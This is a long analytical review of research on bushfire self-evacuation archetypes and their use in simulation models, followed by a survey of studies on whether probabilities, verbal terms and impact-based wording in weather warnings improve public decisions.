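- **Dependent Evacuators** cannot get themselves to safety.
- **Considered Evacuators** have planned to leave and are determined to do so.
- **Community Guided** people look to neighbours and others they trust for advice.
- **Worried Waverers** prepare to defend their homes but fear they lack the experience.
- **Experienced Independents** know how to fight fires and intend to stay.

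Singh, Strahan and colleagues (2021) explain in *What will they do?* how the researchers found these groups. Interviewers telephoned the householders and asked questions drawn from the PADM. The researchers then grouped the householders by their answers using k-means, a form of cluster analysis in which the researcher chooses the number of groups in advance. K-means picks a central point for each group, assigns each person to the nearest point, and moves each point to the average of its group. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers tried every number of groups from three to eight and found seven the most stable.

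*An archetypal perspective on delaying evacuation* repeated the exercise with a 2021 survey of 900 randomly selected residents in Victoria. *Archetypes and change in wildfire risk perceptions, behaviours and intentions among adults* (Campbell, Williamson and colleagues, 2024) used hierarchical clustering in Tasmania, the same method of merging similar people that the Vidourle researchers used. *Weather Forecast and Weather Warning Preferences in Germany* (Schulze and Voss, 2022) made two typologies from one national survey, one of attitudes to the weather and one of responses to a warning. The Canary Islands study used latent class analysis, which assumes that people's answers reflect hidden groups and estimates which group each person probably belongs to.

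| Study | Hazard and place | Sample | Method | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strahan and colleagues | Bushfire near Perth and Adelaide | 457 householders with recent experience of a fire | K-means | Seven, of 31 to 93 people |
| *An archetypal perspective on delaying evacuation* | Bushfire in Victoria | 900 residents of extreme-risk areas, with results for 811 | K-means | The same seven, of 49 to 186 people |
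| Campbell and colleagues | Bushfire in Tasmania | 626 of 1,508 adults, who said their homes were at risk | Hierarchical clustering | Immediate leavers (167), prepared stayers (116), unprepared leavers (83), informed leavers (260) |
| Medina Morales and colleagues | Severe weather in the Canary Islands | 915 people at two universities | Latent class analysis | High (192), partial (327), moderate (184) and low engagement (212) |
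| Schulze and Voss, attitudes | Severe weather in Germany | 1,086 adults | K-means | Weather conscious (36%), weather affected (30%), weather disinterested (35%) |
| Schulze and Voss, responses | Severe weather in Germany | The same 1,086 adults | K-means | Self-protection (29%), constrained freedom to act (2%), no self-protection (20%), ignorant (30%) |

The percentages for the German response types add up to only 81%, so the 2% figure is probably a misprint for about 21%. The Canary Islands paper gives 902 respondents in its abstract but 915 in its results.

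Researchers have also sorted residents by their attitudes to hurricanes. A survey of 1,130 households in Connecticut produced five audiences.

### Why people delay in a bushfire

Australian authorities advise people to leave early but rarely force them to. In the 2021 survey, 48% of residents chose an answer that counts as delay, saying they would protect their property until the fire threatened them, wait to see what the fire was like, or wait for the emergency services to tell them what to do.

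*An archetypal perspective on delaying evacuation* gives a different reason for delay for each type of resident. Threat Deniers do not see themselves as delaying, because they expect no danger. Responsibility Deniers expect the fire service to deal with the fire, and move only when firefighters tell them to or when they realise nobody is coming.

Dependent Evacuators may be old, disabled or without the means to leave. Because the journey will take them a great deal of effort, they want to be sure it is necessary. They then have to find someone to help and wait for that person to arrive. Community Guided people talk to neighbours and members of the local fire brigade until they agree that it is time to act.

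Worried Waverers have bought pumps and done the training, but have never fought a bushfire. They badly want to save both the house and themselves, and cannot decide whether to stay or leave. Experienced Independents are more confident. If their defence fails, for example because a pump breaks or someone is hurt, they have to leave much later than their neighbours did.

The Considered Evacuators are the most surprising group, because they plan to leave but may still leave too late. They first check the warnings, gather the pets, prepare the house to survive unattended and make sure the road is safe. These tasks take time, and someone with a long, careful list may feel well organised despite the delay.

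These reasons are useful because they belong to different stages of the PADM. Threat Deniers have trouble judging the threat and Worried Waverers have trouble judging the options, while Dependent Evacuators may have decided what to do but be unable to do it. A vivid description of the fire might persuade a Threat Denier to leave, but a Dependent Evacuator needs someone to drive them.

However, the article infers people's reasons from what researchers already believed about each type. The answers it reports show only what people intended to do. So when a Considered Evacuator and a Responsibility Denier both said they would protect the property until the fire threatened it, the article explains the same answer in different ways.

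### Do the types plan to do different things?

The table shows what each type in the 2021 survey intended to do in a bushfire. "Delay" combines the three delaying answers, and "already away" means the person would leave home on days of high fire danger, before any fire started.

| Type | People | Stay throughout | Delay | Leave at once | Already away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced Independent | 91 | 68.1% | 30.8% | 0% | 1.1% |
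| Worried Waverer | 49 | 16.3% | 57.1% | 20.4% | 6.1% |
| Threat Denier | 130 | 10.0% | 57.7% | 28.5% | 3.8% |
| Considered Evacuator | 159 | 7.5% | 49.1% | 36.5% | 6.9% |
| Dependent Evacuator | 60 | 5.0% | 53.3% | 38.3% | 3.3% |
| Community Guided | 136 | 3.7% | 37.5% | 41.9% | 16.9% |
| Responsibility Denier | 186 | 3.2% | 51.1% | 38.2% | 7.5% |

Experienced Independents clearly differ from the other types, which are much harder to tell apart. Considered Evacuators are defined as people who leave as soon as they know of a threat, but they were slightly less likely than Responsibility Deniers to say they would do so. Only 12% of Responsibility Deniers said they would wait for the emergency services to tell them what to do, although that is how the typology describes them. Threat Deniers supposedly see no reason to leave, but more than a quarter said they would leave at once.

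The survey offered six possible answers. Comparing each pair of the six types other than Experienced Independents on each answer gives 90 comparisons, of which only three show a statistically significant difference. The groups are small, so the test may have missed some real differences. The gap between Community Guided people and Worried Waverers on leaving at once, 42% against 20%, would matter a great deal if it also appeared in a larger survey.

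The types could still be useful if people with the same intention needed different help. But a fire service that mainly wants to know who will leave early would get most of the relevant information in this typology by identifying the Experienced Independents.

### Does the method find groups or create them?

K-means returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, even when people do not fall into natural groups. For example, it can divide a crowd by height into short, medium and tall groups, even though most crowds have no gap between medium and tall.

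Strahan and colleagues checked their seven types with discriminant analysis, which looks for the formula that best separates groups the researcher has already defined. The formula put 93% of the householders in their original type. When the researchers classified each person with a formula calculated from everyone else, it was right 79% of the time. That is far better than guessing, but a formula that used height would also do very well at sorting people into short, medium and tall groups. The test shows that the boundaries between the types are clear enough to find again, but it doesn't show that the types exist independently of the method.

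A better test is whether the same types appear in similar proportions elsewhere. Strahan and Gilbert (2020), in *The Application of Self-Evacuation Archetypes*, looked for them in the 2018 and 2019 surveys by Victoria's Country Fire Authority. Those surveys and the 2021 survey all covered areas of extreme bushfire risk.

| Type | Perth and Adelaide fires (457 people) | Victoria, 2018–19 (2,042 people) | Victoria, 2021 (811 people) |
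|---|---|---|---|
| Threat Denier | 13.6% | 13.6% | 16.0% |
| Responsibility Denier | 10.3% | 4.8% | 22.9% |
| Dependent Evacuator | 6.8% | 18.5% | 7.4% |
| Considered Evacuator | 17.3% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Community Guided | 18.4% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Worried Waverer | 13.3% | 18.6% | 6.0% |
| Experienced Independent | 20.3% | 6.6% | 11.2% |

The shares of Threat Deniers, Considered Evacuators and Community Guided stay fairly steady. But the share of Responsibility Deniers in Victoria rose almost fivefold within about two years, while the share of Worried Waverers fell by two thirds. Strahan and Gilbert attribute the earlier differences between the fire survivors and the Victorians to age and to several quiet fire seasons. The severe fires of 2019–20 might similarly have changed attitudes before the 2021 survey. A simpler explanation is that the questions changed, since the 2018 and 2019 surveys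 included only six questions for identifying types.

The same group name may also cover different people in different years. In 2018–19, 22% of Experienced Independents said they would remain at home in a bushfire, compared with 68% who said they would stay throughout in 2021. A group in which most people do not plan to stay lacks the main trait that distinguishes Experienced Independents.

Strahan and Gilbert also drafted a scoring sheet so that fire-service staff could work out a householder's type without a computer. Each "no" scores 1 and each "yes" scores 2, but the householder's intention scores between 1 for remaining and 40 for leaving at once. Someone with a total of 25 who intends to remain counts as an Experienced Independent. If they decide to leave at once and change no other answer, their total rises to 64 and they become a Dependent Evacuator. The sheet would then class a skilled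 firefighter as incapable of self-protection. Because intention is part of the score, any later finding that the types differ in their intentions is also partly circular.

In the Canary Islands, two yes-or-no questions nearly define the classes: whether people knew the weather service's colour-coded warnings, and whether they could tell these warnings from civil protection bulletins.

| Class | Knows the warning levels | Knows the difference between the two messages | Finds the terms clear |
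|---|---|---|---|
| High engagement | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Partial engagement | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| Moderate engagement | 85% | 100% | 39% |
| Low engagement | 0% | 0% | 56% |

Everyone who answered no to the question about the two messages falls into the partial or low class, and their answer to the question about warning levels determines which one. Those two classes contain 59% of the sample. Medina Morales and colleagues fitted the classes with a method that assumes answers follow a bell curve. Yes-or-no answers do not, so the method can favour groups in which everybody gives the same answer. The classes may therefore reflect two questions that divided the sample sharply more than they reflect hidden kinds of people.

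The university sample is another limitation. The low-engagement class has an average age of 28, against 45 for the high-engagement class, so part of the contrast may be between students and staff. The label "high risk perception", which applies to 91% of the high-engagement class, also seems to include people who reported only a moderate level of risk and said they would monitor the situation but take limited action. Across all four classes, the label covers 76% of respondents, the same as the share who reported either a high or a moderate level.

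Some of the German types may reflect how people fill in questionnaires. People in the "ignorant" group said they would not know what to do after a warning, but also that they would look for more information, tell other people and secure their property. They also said that they would take risks and that they did not feel affected. Someone could hold all these views, but people who tend to agree with any statement in a survey would give the same answers. The weather-affected group shows a similar pattern. Its members follow forecasts deliberately, yet many said they would ignore forecasts even when there was a severe weather warning.

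Residents do differ. In Tasmania, 65% of prepared stayers were male and 73% had experienced a bushfire, compared with 39% and 37% of unprepared leavers. But most of the types seem best treated as convenient descriptions, because the number of groups depends heavily on the survey and the method. Campbell and colleagues compared their four types with a list of seven that Victoria's Fire Services Commissioner had published in 2013, and found that three kinds of "defender" on that list all corresponded to prepared stayers.

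### Intentions and behaviour

Apart from the original Australian study, the typologies in the table come from people's answers about events that had not happened. Strahan and Gilbert use intention in place of action because earlier research found that intention strongly influences whether people stay or leave. But someone who intends to leave may be at work when the fire starts or never receive the warning. In the German survey, 31% of respondents said that work or other commitments would stop them from responding to a warning of hurricane-force gusts.

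Studies also define "leave" differently. The Victorian survey treated waiting for instructions as delay, while Campbell and colleagues counted anyone who would leave after an official warning as a leaver. They counted anyone who would stay until there was an immediate threat to life as a stayer. Only 29 of the Tasmanians at risk said outright that they would not leave, so most of the 116 prepared stayers must have given some other answer.

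Campbell and colleagues found that women were 25% more likely than men to intend to leave, and people in urban areas 9% more likely than people in rural ones. They compare this with interviews that McLennan and colleagues conducted after the 2009 Black Saturday fires in Victoria. Women had also been more likely to leave during those fires, but living in a town or in the country had made no difference to what people did. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the studies may have defined "urban" differently, or that people's intentions differ from their decisions.

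There is stronger evidence that a household's circumstances predict its behaviour. Singh and colleagues summarise a 2019 review by McLennan and others of research on wildfire evacuation. According to the review, people are more likely to leave, and less likely to delay, when evacuation is mandatory. Farmers are more likely to stay and defend their property. Families with children, disabled members or animals take longer to leave. The review also identifies residents' existing plans, the danger they perceive and their readiness to go as important influences on what they do.

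Emergency managers can find out many of these things without a typology. They know whether they have ordered people to leave and which roads lead to farms, but they would have to interview householders, or guess, to identify the Worried Waverers.

Attitudes may still help predict who leaves. Two neighbours with the same official order, the same distance from the fire and two children each may behave differently because one trusts the fire service and the other doesn't. As with the Vidourle profiles, researchers would need to classify people before the event to test this. They would also need to check whether knowing a person's type improved predictions based on the official order, location and household. Campbell and colleagues suggest using traffic patterns during dangerous fire weather to see whether people follow advice to leave. Researchers could link these records to earlier survey answers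 for part of the test.

### Types in evacuation models

Emergency planners need to know how many cars will be on the road at once. If a computer simulator assumes that everyone reacts alike, it produces large bursts of traffic whenever a warning goes out. Singh and colleagues used the seven Australian types to make the residents in such a simulator react differently. The Victorian emergency services use the simulator to plan for bushfires.

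The program creates a virtual population from census data and gives each person a type according to age, gender and household. Smoke, embers, flames and official messages raise the person's sense of danger by amounts that depend on the type. When this sense of danger passes a first threshold, the person starts to respond, perhaps by driving to collect a relative. The person leaves only after it passes a second threshold.

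Seeing smoke adds 0.3 to a Considered Evacuator's total. Both of this type's thresholds average 0.3, so smoke can be enough to make the person leave. A Threat Denier ignores smoke and official messages but gains 0.2 from embers and 0.5 from flames. The total of 0.7 is above the type's average first threshold of 0.6 but below its average second threshold of 0.8, so a typical Threat Denier would start to respond but not leave, even with the fire in sight.

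The researchers chose these values by hand, using the original study and their own knowledge. At first, 16% of the virtual residents responded to the mildest official message, whereas experience from past fires suggested 1%. They then adjusted the values for official messages until the share of all residents who responded roughly matched past fires, from 1% for the mildest message to 40% for an instruction to evacuate.

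The model can get the totals right and still be wrong about individual types of resident, because many other combinations of values would have produced the same totals. After the adjustment, the instruction to evacuate had its greatest effect on Experienced Independents, the people most determined to stay. In the model, about 64% of them would start to respond to that message alone, compared with 51% of Considered Evacuators. Dependent Evacuators, who expect the emergency services to direct them, no longer responded to official messages at all.

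In *Modelling self-evacuation archetypes to improve wildfire evacuation traffic simulations*, Singh, Bulumulla and colleagues later applied the types to Castlemaine, a town 120 kilometres north-west of Melbourne. They used the original hand-chosen values. They say they had no basis for setting absolute values and aimed only to show how the types differ.

Assigning the types was also difficult. The researchers divided people into 70 combinations of age, gender and household, but the original survey had only 457 respondents, an average of fewer than seven per combination, and some combinations had none. The team generated 16,489 virtual residents and had to remove about a third because they matched nobody in the survey, which left 10,867. They reduced road capacity to compensate, and acknowledge that nobody has validated their method of assigning types.

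To check the simulation, the researchers followed individual virtual residents and compared their decisions with local experts' knowledge, accounts of past fires and the descriptions of the types. When a resident acted in a way that did not fit their type, the researchers changed the parameter values. Because they adjusted the simulation to match the typology, its results cannot be evidence for the typology.

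The model can still help planners ask better questions. In the Castlemaine simulation, some Considered Evacuators and Community Guided people left late because no official warning had reached them, and some residents drove towards the fire to pick up relatives. Planners can look for junctions that jam under many assumptions and put traffic officers there. They may not need seven types of resident for this, because giving residents a range of thresholds at random would also spread out the departures. Running the model both ways and comparing the results would show whether the types change any decision about roads or warnings.

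### Does it help to tailor warnings to types?

Strahan and Gilbert tried out the types at a workshop with ten practitioners who run bushfire safety programmes in Victoria. The practitioners looked at prototype flash cards, each describing a type and how people of that type tend to respond. They thought the cards would help them understand householders quickly and without judging them, and would be useful for training new staff. They also wanted a short questionnaire to identify a person's type, because many of their conversations are brief and with strangers.

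The practitioners' enthusiasm shows that the types make sense to people who know these communities, but not that using the flash cards with householders gets them to leave any earlier. *An archetypal perspective on delaying evacuation* reports that the Country Fire Authority has started to use the research in its safety work, but that programmes based on the types still need to be developed and evaluated.

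In Strahan and Gilbert's survey, 97% of Threat Deniers had not attended a bushfire planning workshop, but 22% had spoken to their local brigade at a community event. A brigade that wants to reach people who see no danger should probably run a stall at the town fair instead of another workshop. This would be sensible even if Threat Deniers turned out not to be a distinct group.

Tailoring the message is worthwhile only if different people respond best to different messages. The German survey asked people to rate several pieces of warning text. The weather disinterested found every piece less threatening and less useful than the other groups did, which shows that they are hard to persuade but is no reason to send them a different text. The other two groups may differ in a more useful way. They rated the traditional texts much alike, but the weather affected rated most of the new ones higher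 than the other group did. However, the warnings were invented, and the researchers still planned to test tailored formats in a final study.

A general message may also work well across groups. Between 2016 and 2023, while Australian authorities were telling everyone to leave early, the share of at-risk Tasmanians who intended to leave rose among both men and women, and in both towns and rural areas. Campbell and colleagues think education campaigns were probably responsible, but still recommend more tailored messages. The cause is uncertain because the two surveys drew their samples differently and there was no comparison group of people who had missed the campaigns.

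A fire service could test tailored advice by dividing households at random into three groups. One would get general advice, another advice written for their own type, and the third advice written for a different type. If the third group prepared just as well as the second, matching the advice to their type would have made no difference. Meanwhile, the service can ask householders whether they have a car, who they would have to collect and how long they would need to pack.

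## Does stating the uncertainty improve decisions?

A forecaster who sees a 30% chance of flooding can put that figure in a warning or leave it out. Researchers have tested how this choice affects members of the public, but they have measured four different outcomes and sometimes treated them as one. Understanding is whether people can say what the forecast means, and trust is whether they believe it. Intention is what they say they would do. Decision quality is how well their choices balance the cost of protection against the losses it prevents.

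A café owner may read that there is a 5% chance of flooding tomorrow, understand and trust the figure, and open as usual. If closing for the day costs £800 and would save £2,000 worth of stock in a flood, the owner's action threshold is 40%, so staying open is a good decision. A study that measured only whether people intended to act would count the warning as a failure.

People can also understand a warning better without making better decisions. In an experiment by Mu and colleagues (2018), participants who saw a risk matrix, a grid showing how likely and how severe the impacts are, understood and trusted the warnings more than those who saw only a colour. But they were no better at choosing when to pay for protection (Taylor, Summers and colleagues, 2023, *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*).

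### Decisions about icy roads

The best evidence on decision quality comes from laboratory tasks run by the psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues at the University of Washington. In one, which Joslyn and Jared LeClerc reported in 2012, participants used forecasts of the overnight low temperature to decide whether to salt roads. Salting costs money every time, but leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night costs more.

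An example with invented prices shows how a percentage can help. Salting costs $1,000 a night and a freeze on unsalted roads costs $6,000, so salting is worthwhile when the chance of freezing is above about 17%. The forecast low is 1°C on 40 nights, with a 5% chance of freezing on 20 of them and a 35% chance on the other 20. If the forecasts are reliable, the roads freeze eight times, once after a 5% forecast and seven times after a 35% forecast.

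| Strategy | Cost of salt | Cost of freezes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never salt | $0 | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Salt every night | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Salt only when the chance is 35% | $20,000 | $6,000 | $26,000 |

Someone who sees only the temperature cannot tell the two kinds of night apart, and can do no better than salt on all 40.

Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, reports that forecasts with percentages helped people distinguish situations that called for precautions from those that didn't, and improved understanding and trust. The benefits did not depend on higher education, which matters because earlier experiments had left it unclear whether everyone could use such forecasts equally well (Grounds, 2016, *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*).

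Older psychological research found that people often reason badly about probability. Those studies compared people's reasoning with a rational standard, while the weather experiments compare people who have a percentage with people who don't, so participants can do better with a percentage and still make many mistakes.

The road-salting task resembles a council official's job more than a resident's situation. Participants make the same choice many times, and each choice has a monetary value attached. A resident may face only one serious flood in twenty years, and may have to collect children and decide what to save without an agreed price for things like family photographs. Taylor and colleagues make a similar criticism of experiments that ask people to act as an organisation's decision-maker.

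### The living review

Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, collected 327 studies of how probability information affects protective action. They intend to keep adding new studies to this living review. Nearly all the studies that compared probabilistic forecasts with single predictions found that probabilities improved decisions, trust, understanding or some combination of these. The 2022 journal edition, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, also concludes that probabilities generally improve decisions if forecasters present them appropriately.

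That is strong support for publishing probabilities, but "some combination" groups different outcomes together. A study that found only greater trust counts in favour of probabilities alongside one that found lower costs. Joslyn is an author of at least eight of the 15 studies that Ripberger and colleagues cite for this finding, so fewer than 15 independent teams have tested it.

The reviewers also found that maps showing a single prediction could sometimes prompt more protective action, while maps showing probabilities could convey changes in risk better. An agency that wants as many people as possible to act might therefore leave the probabilities out, although some of those people would be better off doing nothing.

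### What does a 30% chance refer to?

Many forecasters doubt that the public can use percentages. *People don't understand probabilities*, a 2024 review of research on communicating ensemble forecasts, calls this belief a significant obstacle to publishing them.

Some evidence supports the belief. In several studies that Ripberger and colleagues reviewed, many people could not correctly explain a forecast of a 30% chance of rain. The expected answer was roughly that it rains somewhere in the forecast area on 30% of days like this one. Someone who had never seen that definition might reasonably think it meant rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day.

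Juanchich and Sirota (2018) objected that this answer was needlessly awkward. When they made "30% of simulations predict rain in the forecast area" the correct answer, the vast majority chose it. In 1980, Allan Murphy, who developed the cost-loss model, and his colleagues had similarly concluded that people understood "30% chance" well enough but were unsure what event it described.

Flood warnings can also leave unclear what a probability refers to. "A 30% chance of flooding in the county" could mean water in one field or in a thousand homes. "A 30% chance that the river will reach homes in Mill Lane before noon tomorrow" uses the same percentage but is specific enough for the residents of Mill Lane to act on. It is also harder to produce, because forecasters have to calculate the chance for a single street.

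Long forecast periods can mislead people too. In two of the reviewed studies, people judged an event more likely towards the end of the period, even though the forecast gave one probability for the whole period. A family that hears of a 40% chance of flooding "over the next three days" may therefore assume it has two days to prepare.

Changing the format can alter how a risk feels without changing how well people understand it. Pighin and colleagues (2015) found that pregnant women saw a risk as higher when it was written as "1 in 200" than as "5 in 1,000", though their comprehension did not differ. Like the American emergency managers who read "1 out of every 10 homes" or "0.1", they responded to the format as well as the size of the number. Ripberger and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either percentages or frequencies, and suggest choosing between them according to the task.

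Leaving out the probability does not make people certain, either. Large majorities of the public assume that a single-value forecast may be wrong.

### "Likely" and "possible"

The Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* notes that broadcasters often describe uncertainty in words. This avoids the trouble with percentages, but people disagree about what the words mean.

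Heinrich, Mooney and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,235 Australians online between February and May 2024 for *Flash flood knowledge and uncertainty communication in warnings*. Each participant imagined receiving two warnings for their own location, with wording based on that of the country's Bureau of Meteorology. The warnings said that heavy rain that might cause flash flooding was either "likely" or "possible". Participants then estimated the percentage chance of either the rain or the flood.

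| Word in the warning | Average answer for heavy rain | Average answer for a flash flood |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 73% | 55% |
| Possible | 69% | 51% |

The choice of word changed the answers by only about four percentage points. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100% for both words. The World Meteorological Organization recommends "possible" for a chance of 30–44%, far below the 69% that these Australians gave for possible heavy rain. The German emergency workers in Kox's survey, who answered a different question in another language, put "possible" at 37% on average.

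Some of the variation is reasonable, because participants were thinking of their own homes, and someone on a hilltop should give a lower chance of flooding than someone beside a creek. The warnings also used "likely" and "possible" to describe the rain rather than the flood, so participants had to work out the chance of a flood themselves. But differences in location do not explain why people barely distinguished likely rain from possible rain.

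The sample included 380 people who had worked or volunteered in emergency management. They knew slightly more about flash floods than the 855 members of the public, averaging 1.15 out of 4 on the knowledge questions compared with 0.97. More of them picked all the right protective actions (41%, compared with 32% of the public). The share who got a full score on the difference between "heavy" and "intense" rain was 28% in both groups. The researchers warn that some questions may have been confusing, which could explain the low scores.

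Practitioners were also more confident. On average, they were 75% sure of their answers on the definition of a flash flood, but only 5% got a full score. Heinrich and colleagues did not report whether practitioners read "likely" and "possible" differently from everyone else, so their extra knowledge is not evidence that they would interpret these words more consistently.

The Bureau and a research organisation distributed the survey through their networks, so the respondents were probably more interested in the weather than most Australians. If even they can hardly tell the two words apart, forecasters should not expect the general public to.

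### Why a word works better with a number

Ripberger and colleagues recommend putting a number beside any word for probability, as in "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% to 30% chance) this evening", so that readers don't have to supply their own. Two people who both act once the chance reaches 60% can then make the same decision about a warning of "likely (70% chance)", even if they understand "likely" differently.

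Harris and colleagues (2017) found that people interpreted probability words more accurately when the range of probabilities was stated explicitly. Publishing an official definition elsewhere helps much less, because people do not reliably use a table of definitions unless it is in front of them.

A number also helps people separate how likely an event is from how bad it would be. People tend to read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome is worse. In an example from Ripberger and colleagues, someone might take a "slight chance" of a shower to mean 1–5%, but a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%. A number limits this difference in interpretation, though Windschitl and Weber (1999) found that context could still influence people who had a precise figure.

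A verbal label such as "unlikely" is worth keeping alongside the percentage, because a percentage alone may leave people unsure whether 20% is a lot. Taylor and colleagues cite experiments in which verbal categories helped people use numerical risks. People who are less comfortable with numbers also pay more attention to the story around a risk, and many people prefer to have both words and numbers.

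This evidence is mostly about interpretation and preference, so it doesn't show that more people would leave a flooded street in time. Ripberger and colleagues rated the studies of verbal expressions as generally weaker than those of decision-making. Much of the wider research also comes from medicine, and Craig (2025) found in *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* that most existing reviews of risk communication were about health. But adding a number takes only a few characters, so there is a good case for it even if the benefit turns out to be modest.

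### Trust and intentions in British wind warnings

Britain's Met Office issues yellow, amber and red warnings based on how likely and how severe the impacts are. A red warning always means severe impacts are likely. An amber warning can mean either that moderate impacts are likely or that severe impacts are possible but unlikely. Public warnings usually show only the colour, although someone might cancel a trip if they expected moderate impacts and stay indoors for a long time if they expected severe ones.

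In August 2019, Taylor and colleagues recruited 550 people online, half in Greater London and half in Yorkshire and the Humber, to test the effect of giving people the missing information. They randomly assigned participants to see the warning colour alone, the colour with a text about likelihood and severity, or the colour with the same text and a risk matrix.

Participants used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate the likelihood of strong wind, its severity, their concern and their trust in the warning. They used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate how likely they were to take each of seven actions, such as avoiding travel or checking on vulnerable people. The table shows the average ratings. The two kinds of amber warning appear as one in the colour-only rows because people who saw only the colour could not tell them apart.

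| Warning | Format | Likelihood | Severity | Concern | Trust | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | Colour only | 58 | 54 | 54 | 60 | 3.2 |
| Amber: moderate impacts likely | Text | 60 | 56 | 51 | 63 | 3.1 |
| Amber: moderate impacts likely | Text and matrix | 65 | 63 | 61 | 64 | 3.4 |
| Amber: severe impacts unlikely | Text | 51 | 52 | 46 | 61 | 3.0 |
| Amber: severe impacts unlikely | Text and matrix | 53 | 60 | 54 | 61 | 3.2 |
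| Red | Colour only | 73 | 71 | 71 | 72 | 3.7 |
| Red | Text | 76 | 75 | 71 | 73 | 3.7 |
| Red | Text and matrix | 75 | 75 | 73 | 72 | 3.8 |

Format made no difference to the red warnings. People already treated red as serious, and the extra information matched what they assumed. With amber warnings, the risk matrix raised concern compared with the text alone, even when it showed that severe impacts were unlikely. This may be because a grid with red squares looks alarming.

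Neither format increased trust, which seems to contradict Joslyn's experiments. One reason may be that many people were rating their confidence that the wind would arrive, rather than their trust in the forecaster. Taylor and colleagues suspect this because people gave red warnings the highest trust ratings whatever the format. If so, someone could give a 10% forecast a low rating while fully trusting the forecaster.

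The experiments also differ in whether participants saw outcomes. Taylor and colleagues showed people only warnings. In the road-salting task, participants could see a forecast turn out to be wrong, and a probability makes an error easier to accept. LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, reasoned that a forecast might seem more correct if the weather fell within its predicted range. Stating the uncertainty may therefore build little trust before the event but more afterwards, including after a false alarm.

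Vague statements of uncertainty, such as a reminder that forecasts are only estimates and nobody can be sure of the future, don't help people make decisions. Howe and colleagues (2019) found that such statements can also reduce trust.

Londoners were also more concerned about the amber warnings than people in Yorkshire and the Humber, and more willing to act on them. People in the north may feel used to wind, but the Met Office already adjusts its warnings to what each region can withstand. A Yorkshire resident who discounts an amber warning may therefore be correcting for this a second time, as England's flood officers could sometimes do.

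### A small chance of severe harm

Many people who write warnings worry that residents will ignore a warning that gives only a 10% chance of disaster. The British results partly support this concern. Among people who received likelihood information, the amber warning of unlikely but severe impacts produced the lowest ratings for likelihood, severity, concern, trust and intention. They rated its severity below that of the warning about moderate impacts. They seem to have combined likelihood and severity into a general sense of how bad the day would be.

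Some theories had predicted the opposite. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2003 that people focus on a frightening outcome and neglect its probability. Wind warnings may be too familiar to frighten British residents in that way. Research on flood insurance suggests that some people neglect the probability of a rare flood while others dismiss the flood altogether.

But the objection is to including the probability at all, and the evidence on that is weaker. The text about unlikely severe impacts reduced average concern from 54 to 46 compared with the colour alone. Average intention was 3.0 with the text and 3.2 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among people who also saw the risk matrix, neither concern nor intention was noticeably lower than with the colour alone.

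The participants also read that there was a low likelihood of severe impacts, with no percentage given. Taylor and colleagues think this wording may have unintentionally made the danger seem smaller. A warning of "a 10% chance of falling trees and blocked roads" might have had a different effect.

Even if fewer people act when a warning states a probability, some of those who don't act may be making a better decision. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a flood that would destroy an £8,000 car. Moving the car uphill takes half an hour, which the owner values at £10, so it is worth doing at any probability above about 0.1%. The café owner, whose threshold is 40%, should stay open. The warning should therefore lead the car owner to act but not the café owner.

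Forecasters can state the uncertainty and recommend an easy precaution. They could say, for example, that the river will probably stay within its banks but has a 5% chance of flooding, and advise people to move their cars tonight and check the forecast at 7 a.m. Taylor and colleagues suggest a similar warning that describes the most likely outcome, mentions the worse one and advises people to follow updates, but they did not test it.

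It might also help to compare the chance with its usual level, as one of the displays for German emergency managers did. A 5% chance sounds small, but it is 50 times the usual level if the usual chance on a November night is 0.1%.

Leaving out the probability also has a drawback, because residents can't tell what threshold the authorities used, just as a council can't tell what threshold a forecaster used in a yes-or-no forecast. When lives are at risk and time is short, the authorities should tell people to leave, but they can include the probability in an evacuation order without making evacuation optional.

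### Impact-based warnings in surveys and real storms

Forecasters can also describe the likely damage. An impact-based warning might say that the wind will bring down large branches and disrupt traffic, while a standard warning would give only the wind's strength. Experts widely believe that this helps people respond, and several surveys support this view.

In an experiment reported in *To act or not to act* (Weyrich, 2020), participants imagined hiking in the Swiss mountains when a thunderstorm warning arrived. Those who read an impact-based warning were more likely to say they would protect themselves than those who read a standard one, whether or not the warning included advice. When it did include advice, they also found it clearer and more credible. However, Perreault and colleagues (2014) found no effect on intentions, and in a survey on tornadoes, describing worse damage no longer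 made people more willing to act beyond a certain point.

Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues (2020), in *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making*, tested impact-based warnings in real weather. Between December 2018 and February 2019, users of the Swiss weather app Wetter-Alarm received wind warnings that were randomly either standard or impact-based. About 2,600 people gave usable answers to a short survey linked at the end of each warning, and 1,426 of them said the warning affected their safety or daily routine. Of these, 61% had already changed or cancelled their activities, 30% still planned to, and 9% did neither.

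The researchers scored each person's response from 1 (planned no action) to 5 (had already cancelled an activity or taken another protective measure). Impact-based warnings had no detectable effect on this score. People didn't understand these warnings any better, and the warnings raised their concern only slightly.

Weyrich and colleagues attribute the difference from the surveys to fear. Someone imagining a storm at home can calmly weigh the warning, while someone facing a real storm may react to the threat itself, in which case a list of likely damage adds little. The researchers point out that people responded more strongly to severe warnings and to warnings read during the storm or shortly before it.

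The timing result is weaker evidence than it looks. On the researchers' scale, "plan to protect" scored 3 and "did adapt" scored 4. A commuter who read the warning at breakfast and planned to cancel an evening trip would have scored 3, and 5 after cancelling it. People who answered earlier had less time to act on their plans, so they would tend to score lower even if fear had no effect.

A simpler explanation is that the two warnings were very similar. Both included the severity and advice, which most European weather services do not include in a standard warning. If a warning already advises people to avoid forests and secure loose objects, adding "falling of big branches" gives them little new information. The similarity would also explain why people understood both versions equally well.

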